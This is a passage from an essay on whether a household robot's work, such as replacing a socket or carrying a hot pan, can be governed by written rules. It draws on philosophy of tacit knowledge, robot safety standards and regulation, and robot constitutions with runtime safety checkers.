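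A robot could have the same weakness if all its training examples showed dead circuits. HSE recommends that workers learn to recognise when a job has changed and know whom to tell. The written instructions for a robot could be short: stop, keep people away, switch off the supply and call an electrician. But a robot that discovers the fault while holding a bare wire can't safely freeze or let go. It has to first move the wire clear of the metal box and anyone nearby, and it would need to practise that movement before it encountered a live wire in someone's home.

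## Whether unwritten skill can be written down

Several philosophers have made arguments that, put together, seem to show that no rule book could ever be enough for the socket job. The combined argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled people know more than they can say.
2. Applying a rule takes skill, and a further rule can't supply that skill, because applying the further rule takes skill too.
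3. So no set of rules, however long, is enough to produce competent action.

This argument is broader than Hart's point about open texture because it also covers rules whose meaning nobody disputes. If it is right, more thorough drafting would never close the gaps that fieldworkers found on building sites.

### What skilled people can't say

The first premise comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he points out that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

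Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people attend to what their tool is touching, not to the hand holding it. Someone who has just started using a stick to feel their way blindfold notices it jerking against the hand. With practice, they stop noticing the hand and feel the end of the stick touching things. An electrician probably feels a screw tighten at the tip of the screwdriver in the same way. Polanyi thinks that turning attention back to the hand spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. This would explain why experts often give poor instructions when asked.

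Polanyi also cites experimental evidence that people can learn a pattern they can't state. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they picked the wrong ones.

But the experimenters could easily have stated it, since they had chosen the syllables. Polanyi accepts that outsiders can sometimes find out what a skilled person can't report, for example by filming and analysing movements, although he thinks such studies are always incomplete. The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim about what experts can tell us, but much weaker as a claim about what an engineer with instruments could discover.

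### Tightening a screw by feel

Many electricians believe they can feel when a terminal screw is tight enough. A loose screw can cause the joint to overheat, and an overtightened one can damage the terminal or break strands of the wire. EC&M's *Do You Have a Calibrated Arm?* describes a test of this belief. In 2009, 402 people, most of them at trade shows and inspectors' meetings, tightened a large terminal with an ordinary hand tool. A sensor measured the turning force, or torque, and only the tester could see the reading. The target was 275 pound-inches, and anything within 20% counted as adequate.

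Electricians were no better at this than people who had never made an electrical connection. Many participants predicted they would overtighten the screw, but very few did. Leviton, a socket manufacturer, cites research, possibly the same tests, in which only about 25% of connections made without a torque tool were within 20% of the target.

The test has some weaknesses. An employee of a cable manufacturer wrote the article. The comparison group was small, because only 208 participants said whether they were electricians and 36 of those were not. The terminals were much bigger than those on a socket, for which EC&M gives a standard torque of 12 pound-inches. But if decades of practice gave people a reliable feel for tightness, some sign of it should have appeared among the 172 electricians.

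These electricians seem to have been more confident than skilled, probably because electricians rarely hear about the terminals they leave loose. People can acquire tacit knowledge only if they find out about their mistakes, as cyclists do at once when they lose balance and fall. A robot's maker would do well to test whether electricians can judge something by feel before trying to copy that skill.

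A torque screwdriver lets an electrician tighten a connection to a set value instead of by feel. NEMA's *Using Torque Tools for Terminating Building Wire* (2021), a bulletin from the American electrical manufacturers' association, explains that the 2017 National Electrical Code first required a torque tool wherever the manufacturer specifies a value. The 2020 edition also allows other approved means, such as bolts that shear off at the right torque. Electricians had been slow to adopt the tools voluntarily. Only 36 of the 402 people in the test said they always used one.

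However, the torque value covers only part of making a good joint. An electrician on an online forum, in a thread called *Torque Screwdrivers*, argues that a good connection depends on how the installer trims, shapes and settles the cable, and that compulsory torque tools might lower standards. This is one anonymous opinion, but the point about preparation is sound, because a screw can reach exactly 12 pound-inches while clamping plastic insulation instead of copper. Some of the preparation can also be specified as a measurement, such as how much insulation to strip off, which reduces but doesn't eliminate what the installer must judge by eye and hand.

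### Why a rule can't apply itself

The second premise comes mainly from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argues against the view, held by many philosophers of his day, that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then carrying it out. He replies that considering a rule can also be done intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act had to follow an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would need another before it, and so on forever, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

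He imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule, tactic and tip he can think of. The bad player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which tip fits the position or how to use it. Similarly, an apprentice could recite "test every conductor" and still overlook a wire folded into the back of the box. A supervisor could add "look behind the other wires", but the apprentice also has to know how to look properly. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point in *Acting Automatically* about screwdriver instructions, which help only people who already know what a screw is.

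Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a similar problem with an example from arithmetic. A pupil learns to count up in twos and does so correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, sincerely thinking he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil could misunderstand any explanation. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people do when they follow the rule. People learn this through training and shared practice.

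*Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument. On any reading, the argument strongly supports the claim that people must at some point act without consulting a further rule. But machines can do this too. A torque screwdriver's clutch slips at the set torque, so the tool stops tightening without consulting a rule. A computer's circuits likewise carry out an instruction without looking up another on how to do so. Jason Stanley, a later critic of Ryle, also argued that automatic mechanisms can stop the regress of rules.

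Ryle would say that a clutch has no intelligence. He distinguished drill, the repetition by which a circus seal learns its tricks, from training, which teaches a person to judge and correct their own performance. Drill is enough for stopping at 12 pound-inches, but not for noticing that the screw has gone in crooked. A robot would need some way to notice this, and the regress argument doesn't settle the practical question of whether it will have one.

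Ryle also thought skills could be described. He wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he valued written rules as aids for beginners. But he thought the practice has to come first: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." So the combined argument's conclusion is true but modest. Someone or something must be able to apply a rule book, but the book may still specify very exactly what the work should be.

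### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

The British sociologist Harry Collins thinks tacit knowledge seems more mysterious than it is because people treat several things as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds according to why nobody has written them down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't. As Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, they may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise that someone else needs to be told. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had succeeded using written sources alone. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of his work, one reason was that a particular wire had to be short, and scientists who copied a working laser made it short without knowing that this mattered.

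Once somebody understood the problem, one sentence in the instructions could have solved it. The same was true of the crane hook at Cardington, which had to face outwards. A machine could also learn such details without words, by copying a good example closely enough. But a copier who doesn't know why the wire is short will copy useless or dangerous details just as closely.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, and here Collins returns to the bicycle. Polanyi had worked out a formula for staying upright:

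r ∝ v² / α

The rider has to steer in a curve towards the side the bicycle is tipping. The radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt, so at twice the speed and the same tilt, the curve should be four times as wide. Nobody can ride by doing this calculation, but Collins suggests that a robot might, because it could react much faster. Similarly, he points out that skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they learned as beginners, but a typing machine doesn't have this problem.

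*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins is describing the task rather than the knowledge, because a machine that types doesn't change what the typist knows or put it into words. That seems right as philosophy, but it matters little to someone building a robot, who wants the screw tightened and doesn't need the electrician's skill explained. A machine can therefore have the equivalent of somatic knowledge without words if its sensors and hands are good enough, though they aren't yet good enough for work inside a wall box.

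*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in that society expect of bread. A socket job involves similar judgements, such as whether a crack in the plaster beside the new cover plate matters, or whether to wake a resident asleep in the next room before switching off the power. The nurse who took off her shoes before crossing a cream carpet was using this kind of knowledge.

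Collins doesn't see how anyone could make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he allows that a scientific breakthrough might change that. He also denies that machines know anything, because they don't share our social life. But a robot only has to behave as a considerate visitor would, whether or not that counts as knowledge. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing and video could pick up many customs that nobody has listed as rules. It would have more trouble with the customs of a particular household, which may not appear in any training data.

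Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. It would be a mistake to call the whole socket job tacit because one part is, or to assume that a robot with excellent manual skill has also learned manners.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true went largely unchallenged for decades. Then Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Part of the argument is grammatical. Someone who knows where the breaker is, or when to switch it off, knows a fact that answers a question. "She knows how to tighten the screw" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a fact about some method, namely that it is a way for her to tighten the screw.

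The obvious objection is that someone could watch an electrician, correctly think "that is a way to do it", and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson answer that knowing how requires grasping this fact in a practical way, as something to do and not just something to watch. They also deny that knowing how always brings ability, since a ski instructor may know how to do a jump she isn't strong enough to do herself.

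In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) replies that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Their critics also suspect that the "practical way" of grasping a fact is the same thing Ryle called knowing how. In *Skill*, a later paper, Stanley and Williamson (2017) stress that knowledge depends on skill, as when a baseball fielder's skill lets them know where a ball will land.

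The dispute matters less for writing rules than it may seem, because neither view settles how much of the socket job written rules can't cover. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the electrician knows a fact, "*this* is the way to do it", where "this" refers to a movement that she has to show or feel. Printing that sentence in a manual wouldn't teach a reader the movement. If Ryle is right, an engineer could still measure the movement and build a machine that makes it.

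### When a formula or a checklist does better

There is much more direct evidence against trusting unwritten judgement. In 1965 the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality questionnaire results of 861 psychiatric patients and asked them whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He compared their answers with a formula that added three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracted two others and checked whether the total reached 45. The formula was right for 70% of the patients. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them scored 67%.

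The clinicians might have done better if they had met the patients, but the result is typical. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and that experts were clearly better in at most about a sixth of the studies.

A formula has the advantage of weighing the same facts the same way every time. It might help with the brittle cable by combining the cable's age, its insulation reading and the number of visible cracks. Developing the formula would first require records of which cables later failed, and a person or machine would still have to spot the cracks.

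The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a 19-item list, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. They compared 3,733 operations before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

There were no comparison hospitals, so other changes may account for some of the improvement. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly, which is close to what Ryle would have predicted.

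Goldberg's formula and the surgical checklist support different conclusions. The formula replaced the expert's judgement, while the checklist left the cutting to surgeons and helped only with steps that skilled people know but sometimes forget. The shut-off sequence for a circuit is a list like the surgical one, and the Ontario electricians who skipped the locks and tester checks are a good argument for using it.

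### Rules from above and rules from practice

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about workplace rules. *Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two models of them. In the first, experts write the rules and impose them on workers as fixed limits on their behaviour. In the second, rules are patterns that workers build up from experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to the situation.

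Under the first model, breaking a rule is bad behaviour that managers should stamp out. Under the second, it is sometimes unavoidable and even necessary, because no rule fits every case. The first model would therefore class Paul as an offender for taking off his helmet when it blocked his view in a confined space, but under the second he may be an expert.

*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the strengths and weaknesses that Hale and Borys found in rules imposed from above and rules developed in practice. Rules from above are easy for regulators to check and for novices to follow, but every exception makes the rule book longer, and the model treats workers as "dumb robots". Rules from practice draw on expertise, but outsiders can't see them, novices can't look them up, and an expert's sensible adaptation is hard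 to distinguish from a mistake.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues then looked for both models in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. Interviews with 12 of them produced 33 situations, nearly all involving a conflict between following the rules and another goal, such as safety or getting the work done. In 22 of these situations, the staff had developed a routine for getting round the problem. Some routines were harmless, such as a single file with shortcuts to all the procedures that crews had to carry. But 12 of the 22 broke a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible to anyone outside the squadron.

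The routines usually improved productivity. Four made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier, but only one had been tested for new risks. The researchers chose the squadron because it seemed good at this sort of improvisation, and they rated the effects themselves from what the staff told them, so the results can't show how well improvisation works in general. They do show why hidden improvisation is a problem even when the people doing it are competent, since nobody had found out which four routines added risk.

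Hale and Borys want to combine the models. The people who follow the rules would help to write them, and would keep discussing with supervisors where the rules don't fit. In the earlier *Regulatory Overload*, Hale, Borys and Adams (2011) distinguish rules that set a goal, rules that set out a process for managing a risk, and rules that require a specific action. They think almost all rules have exceptions. "Lock the breaker before opening the box" is an action rule, and for a robot it could be nearly absolute. For the brittle cable, a process rule for deciding when to stop and call an electrician would be better.

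Robots can be designed for "dumb" obedience, and there is a good reason to do this for the most dangerous steps. When a road crew adapts a rule, the change affects one stretch of road, but a robot's adaptation could spread to thousands of homes through a software update before anyone had looked at it. Robots that only obey will keep meeting cases their rules don't fit, but they could report those cases instead of quietly working around them. The rule-writers would then get the kind of information that the Dutch squadron didn't share.

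### Learning and checking what nobody can state

Even if nobody can state a skill, a machine may be able to learn it, and a rule may be able to check the result. The people in the shock experiment learned a pattern they couldn't state, and everyone who rides a bicycle has done something similar. Ryle thought skills came from practice, with criticism and examples, and robots can have all of these in some form.

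Checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't cook can still tell that an omelette is burnt. A voltage test can show that a wire is dead without anyone explaining how the electrician worked out which breaker to switch off.

Terminal screws are harder to check than this. The NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Tightening Torque Inspection and Responsibility* (2019) allows inspectors in North Carolina to touch and tug a wire, but never to put a tool on an installer's terminal. The installer is responsible for the torque. NEMA advises against retightening a terminal to check it, and suggests that inspectors look at the tools' calibration certificates, watch some of the work, or use photos and video. A robot that logged the torque on every screw and photographed the bare copper under it would provide better evidence than most electricians now do.

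All these checks depend on somebody having decided what counts as a good result. The manufacturer has decided that for a terminal, but nobody has a complete answer for Collins's loaf of bread, or for how much disturbance a sleeping resident should tolerate for a new socket. A robot might learn to handle that disturbance well, but a person, probably the resident, would have to judge whether it had.

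## What safety standards for robots specify

Product safety standards partly define what counts as a safe robot. They mostly set out how a manufacturer should work out which precautions a machine needs, and less often set limits. The main standard for household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published the current edition in 2014 and is replacing it. The contents list of the draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows that for most hazards the draft covers safe design first, then guards and controls, then information for the user, and finally how to check that the precautions work.

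### Carrying a hot pan past a child

Suppose a parent asks a robot to carry a frying pan from the stove to the table while a three-year-old plays on the kitchen floor. The manufacturer has to consider such cases before selling the robot, starting by listing what could go wrong. The draft's headings include extreme temperatures, power failure, collisions, instability while carrying loads, and the robot's own decisions, and carrying the pan involves all of them. The robot could walk into the child, spill oil as it turns, or lose power while holding the pan.

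The manufacturer then estimates the risk from how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how easily the person could avoid it. Hot oil can scar a child for life, and a three-year-old can't easily avoid it. The likelihood is harder to judge because it depends on how families cook and how often the robot makes mistakes.

These estimates determine how reliable the safety controls must be. The draft takes its approach partly from ISO 13849, which grades controls from a to e. At level d, a control must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of use. One robot would take more than a century to run that long, but at that limit, 10,000 robots working three hours a day would have about one such failure a month. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because no child would be nearby. A bigger problem is that the grades suit parts that break down, whereas a vision model can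 overlook a child when nothing is broken.

To reduce the risk, the manufacturer starts with the design, because a safe design doesn't rely on a sensor working at the right moment. The manufacturer could limit the robot's speed, supply a lidded carrier for hot food, or rule out carrying hot pans. It then adds controls, such as a sensor that stops the robot when a child comes close. Warnings come last. The manufacturer can use the manual to warn parents to keep children out of the kitchen, but the child can't read it and the parent may have asked the robot for help because they were busy.

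A manufacturer probably couldn't exclude the task with a line in the manual either. The 2014 edition of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* covers a robot's intended purpose and also "conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". If a robot accepts spoken requests for household chores, its manufacturer can hardly argue that a request involving a frying pan was unforeseeable.

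The standard and the documents it cites settle some questions about the pan and leave others open:

| Question | How the manufacturer answers it |
|---|---|
| At what temperature does a surface burn skin? | With a number from a standard on hot surfaces |
| How far from a person must the robot start to stop? | With a formula that assumes a walking speed |
| How reliable must the stopping system be? | By following a procedure for estimating risk |
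| Does the pan need a lid? | By its own choice, after assessing the risk |
| Should the robot wait until the child has left? | By its own choice, after assessing the risk |

### Numbers that fit adults better than children

The hot-surface standard, ISO 13732-1, gives burn thresholds for different materials and lengths of contact. The threshold for one minute of contact is 51°C. This is useful for a robot's casing, but a frying pan is hot enough to burn at a brief touch. The draft lists extreme temperatures under "emissions", next to noise and radiation, which suggests that the entry is meant more for heat from the robot than for heat from a householder's pan.

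The formula for stopping distance comes from ISO 13855, a standard for machinery:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the person and the danger. K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the machine takes to detect the person and stop, and C is an allowance for a person reaching past the point of detection. The standard's usual value of K for a walking person is 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, K × T is 0.8 metres. A robot moving at half a metre per second could travel another 0.25 metres in that time. Even without the allowance for reaching, it has to react when the person is just over a metre away.

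A child running at 3 metres per second would increase that distance to 1.75 metres. A robot that kept this distance in a small kitchen would hardly ever reach the table. A footnote in the ISO draft requires manufacturers who use the ISO 13855 figures to consider whether those figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", so the manufacturer has to justify the figure or find a better one.

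Limits on contact force have the same weakness. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) warned that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. Its introduction said that future editions might have fuller figures for children, older people and pregnant women.

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force and pressure that industrial robots may exert on people working beside them. A robot may press steadily on the chest with up to 140 newtons, or knock it briefly with up to 280. The force limits came from a review of injury research, and the pressure limits from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard incorporated this specification.

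A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of an average three-year-old, so a limit low enough to avoid bruising an adult worker could be far too high for a child. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, and argues for keeping robots away from people until they are "100% safe". Stoves and other household machines don't meet that test. A force limit for a child's chest would be more useful, and ISO has started work on new contact thresholds. The *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, lists the project at an early stage.

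Both editions of ISO 13482 also mention a speed of 20 kilometres per hour, but only to exclude faster robots from the standard. That speed would be unsafe in a kitchen, because the robot would cross the room in under a second.

### Which standard applies to a humanoid at home

In June 2026 ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2014 edition remains in force until ISO publishes the new one. The 2024 draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that use lifts. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have their own standards.

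The new edition may also give less protection to pets and property. The 2014 edition includes them "where appropriate", while the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and mentions neither. A manufacturer might therefore have less reason to consider whether putting the pan down could hurt the cat.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for household appliances, is preparing a second standard for robots in the home, IEC 63682. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, explains that appliances people used to operate by hand are gaining various degrees of autonomy, and it excludes robots that come under ISO 13482. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers indoor appliances and was open to objections until 15 July 2026. If the final version keeps the exclusion,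 a cooker with a built-in robot arm would probably come under IEC 63682, and a humanoid that carries the pan to the table would come under ISO 13482.

Neither standard is specifically about humanoids. For most machines, cutting the power is the safest emergency response. But Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that humanoids depend on continuous active control and can fall over without it. An emergency stop could therefore make the robot fall on the child and spill the hot oil on them.

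ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and refers manufacturers of household robots to ISO 13482. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids, so it might not cover a robot carrying a pan of hot oil, even in a factory.

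The draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on stability, including while a robot carries a load and after a collision. But the manufacturer also needs a stopping sequence for the pan. The robot might have to keep the pan level, turn it away from the child, put it down and only then lower itself to the floor. A standard could require that sequence, and a laboratory could test it with cold water.

More standards for humanoids are likely, but not soon. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports on a group of more than 60 people who spent over a year looking for gaps in existing standards. They called for measurable tests of stability, including how a robot behaves when it falls, and for guidelines on interaction with people. Their leader, Aaron Prather, expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months, until 2027 or 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies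 couldn't safely put humanoids to work around people before then. 1X still planned to deliver its first robots to homes in 2026. It could do so because ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### What the law adds

European law gives robot standards legal weight without making them compulsory. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Both mostly state the results a machine must achieve, and a manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised for the purpose is presumed to comply. New Zealand's Acceptable Solutions work much the same way for buildings.

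Recognition can be slow. NSAI reports that reviewers assessed 243 European standards in the year to March 2025 and found 198 non-compliant, which delayed updates. The draft of ISO 13482 has annexes that match its clauses to both the old law and the new one, but manufacturers can't assume it will be recognised quickly.

The new regulation is more specific about robots that learn. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body to check systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. NSAI links this requirement to AI that performs safety functions. A manufacturer might therefore avoid the outside check by using conventional sensors and software for emergency stops, even if a learned model controls everything else the robot does.

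For machines whose behaviour can change, the risk assessment must also cover their movements and tasks after sale. The manufacturer must ensure the machine stores data each time its safety software makes a decision. After an accident with the pan, an investigator could learn from that record when the robot detected the child. The record might not show why the robot accepted the request to carry the pan, because accepting a request may not count as a safety function.

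In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a household robot's safety before it goes on sale. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report the defect within 24 hours, and the government can seek a recall. Certification by a testing laboratory is generally voluntary, though some retailers ask for it. American law therefore acts mostly after a product has proved dangerous, which may be too late to protect its first owners.

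### Lee's criticism of the new edition

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on people as well as the robot, because they change each other's behaviour.

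The child in the kitchen might behave this way. When the child comes close, the robot stops, and the child finds this funny and runs at it again to make it stop. If the robot backs away, it may back into the stove. Each movement could be within the robot's speed and force limits while the situation gets more dangerous.

Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but says it has no binding pass marks, test methods or enforcement for hazards that come from human-robot interaction. Lee also objects that any standard has to treat some people's behaviour as normal, and that the working groups don't systematically include those most affected, especially older adults.

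The standard's introduction gives reasons for leaving so much to the manufacturer. Hazards are often unique to a particular robot system, and the risk depends on the robot's purpose and on how people install, program and operate it. Precautions can therefore differ from those in the standard, and a risk assessment determines which ones the robot needs. This is a good reason not to set one speed for every robot, but a weaker reason for having no figures for children, since children are much the same whichever robot they encounter.

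The 2024 draft has sections on verification for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, so IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview goes too far when it describes the revision as having no limits or test methods. Lee's claim is narrower and more convincing. Enforcement is a job for governments, since ISO has no power to inspect robots.

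Lee's best argument is about who counts as normal. A formula that uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second includes a choice about this, which a parent buying a robot would never see.

Members of the committee may agree with Lee about the aim. Paul Yu, an engineer in the ISO group responsible for service robots, writes in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026) that a robot must stay safe when children run suddenly, when older people walk slowly, and when someone uses it "incorrectly". This is hard to turn into a test. Lee proposes asking whether the robot's engagement with people stays safe across the full range of human conditions, but doesn't propose a pass mark in the interview. A laboratory could start with child-sized dummies that approach at different speeds, stop, and come back, but it couldn't test every way a three-year-old might play with the robot.

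### China's draft rules for conduct

China's government is trying to regulate how humanoid robots treat people, as well as the physical harm they can do. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard, one of nine standards planned for humanoids. According to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026), the standard is aimed at robots that work closely with people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. The other eight cover matters such as mechanical safety, chargers and data recording.

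Several of the proposed rules would be easy to check. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. It would need a one-touch control for its emotional mode, which an inspector could test by pressing it. It would also need a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible.

Other provisions depend on judgement. The draft would bar robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them, but a lonely person might grow attached to a robot that only carries in the shopping. The draft would also require users to confirm any intimate contact in advance. This rule is clear for most adults, but a care robot would need something more for a person with dementia who agrees to be helped with washing and then forgets.

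The draft shows that a standard can contain rules about conduct, and that some of them can be as definite as the height of a stair. It is too early to know whether the rules would work. The public can comment only from 3 to 9 December, and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping with the drafting. These companies know what their machines can do, but they also have a commercial interest in rules their machines already meet. None of the provisions Stan describes would help a robot decide whether to carry a hot pan past a child.

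### Whether the task is a good idea

ISO 13482 comes closest to addressing this question in its clause on autonomous decisions, which takes up about a page of the 2024 draft. The 2014 edition calls the hazard "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", but a decision can be incorrect only if there is a correct one to compare it with. The correct decision is easy to identify when the robot mistakes a hot pan for a cold one, but harder when it identifies everything correctly and a parent still wants the hot pan on the table with a child nearby. The robot could carry the pan slowly, wait, ask the parent to pick up the child, or refuse, and a manufacturer could probably defend any of these choices in a risk assessment.

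The standard doesn't cover the quality of the robot's work on the house either. It deals with hazards from using the robot, such as someone's hand getting trapped in one of its joints while it replaces the worn kitchen socket. The electrical code covers any terminal that the robot leaves loose.

A committee could close part of this gap quite easily. The draft of ISO 13482 already cites more than 25 other standards, on subjects from noise to hot surfaces. For any robot sold to do electrical work, it could also require the finished work to comply with the local wiring code. A laboratory could check this by having the robot replace sockets in sample walls. The test would show whether the robot can do the job properly, but not whether it would ask if the refrigerator holds insulin before switching off the power.

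## Giving a robot its rules in writing

A manufacturer that meets every product standard may still have to decide what its robot should do when a parent asks for the hot pan. One option is to give the robot written rules. Isaac Asimov made this idea famous in a 1942 story with three laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human. For decades, engineers had no way to use such laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes an objection roboticists raised in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

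AI models that can read English have removed this obstacle. A *robot constitution* is a list of behavioural rules, written in ordinary language and given to the AI model that directs a robot. Google's AutoRT, a system for collecting robot training data, had an early one. The news site OODA Loop describes it as "safety-focused prompts" that told the model to avoid tasks involving humans or animals. Robots can also have numerical limits on movement, which separate software enforces regardless of the model's output.

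### Checking an action against a text

The simplest way to use a constitution is to put it at the start of the model's prompt, before the camera image and the request, so that the model uses the rules when planning. A stricter design also has a model check each proposed action against the rules. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, a robot chef with a lit stove is told to leave the kitchen unattended. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the checker, classified this as a violation of the constitution, gave the risk of fire as the reason, cited the rule on hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first.

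*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such checks on the request before planning starts, on each action before the robot begins it, and at certain irreversible moments within an action, currently only opening the gripper and pouring. For each check, a fast model takes the camera images and the 13 written rules and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. If the request scores too low, the task ends. If an action or an irreversible moment scores too low, the software blocks it, and the planner has to find another way or stop. For example, when the planner proposed carrying a cup of water over a laptop, the check rejected the route and the planner chose a route around the laptop.

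If a robot with this system replaced the worn kitchen socket, the software would check the request and then each step, such as removing the cover plate. It would not check again when the robot's fingers reached a bare wire, because touching a wire is neither a release nor a pour.

### Limits on movement

A numerical limit doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents software for testing AI-controlled robots, describes a robot arm with a guard that replaces any command outside the arm's operating limits with the nearest permitted value.

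Limits can also depend on what is happening around the robot. One standard method, the *control barrier function*, slows the robot smoothly as it approaches a boundary. For the distance to a person, the constraint can take this form:

d′ ≥ −α (d − d_min)

Here d is the distance between the robot and the nearest person, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and d′ is the rate at which the distance is changing, which is negative when they are getting closer. The constant α sets how sharply the robot must slow down. Suppose d_min is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. When a child stands 1.5 metres away, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.75 metres it may approach at up to 0.25 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it must stop approaching. If the model commands a faster movement, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the constraint.

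An engineer can write similar limits for force, position or the torque on a terminal screw. Software could also enforce some rules about the order of steps, for example by keeping the robot's hand out of the socket box until the log contains a completed voltage test.

The formula is exact, but it works only if its inputs are right. If the cameras miss the child, d is wrong and the limit gives no protection. Constraints can also conflict. A child who runs at the robot closes the distance however the robot moves, so the software may require the robot to retreat faster than it can, or towards the stove.

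More importantly, the distance formula treats a robot carrying hot oil the same as one carrying a towel. An engineer could set a larger d_min for hot loads, but the system would still have to recognise that a load is hot. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Avoiding such mistakes is part of *semantic safety*, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they mean in context.

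### How hospital reports became rules

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, the first large test of robot constitutions, in March 2025. It consists of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

Some questions began as ordinary video frames of robots and people doing tasks in homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

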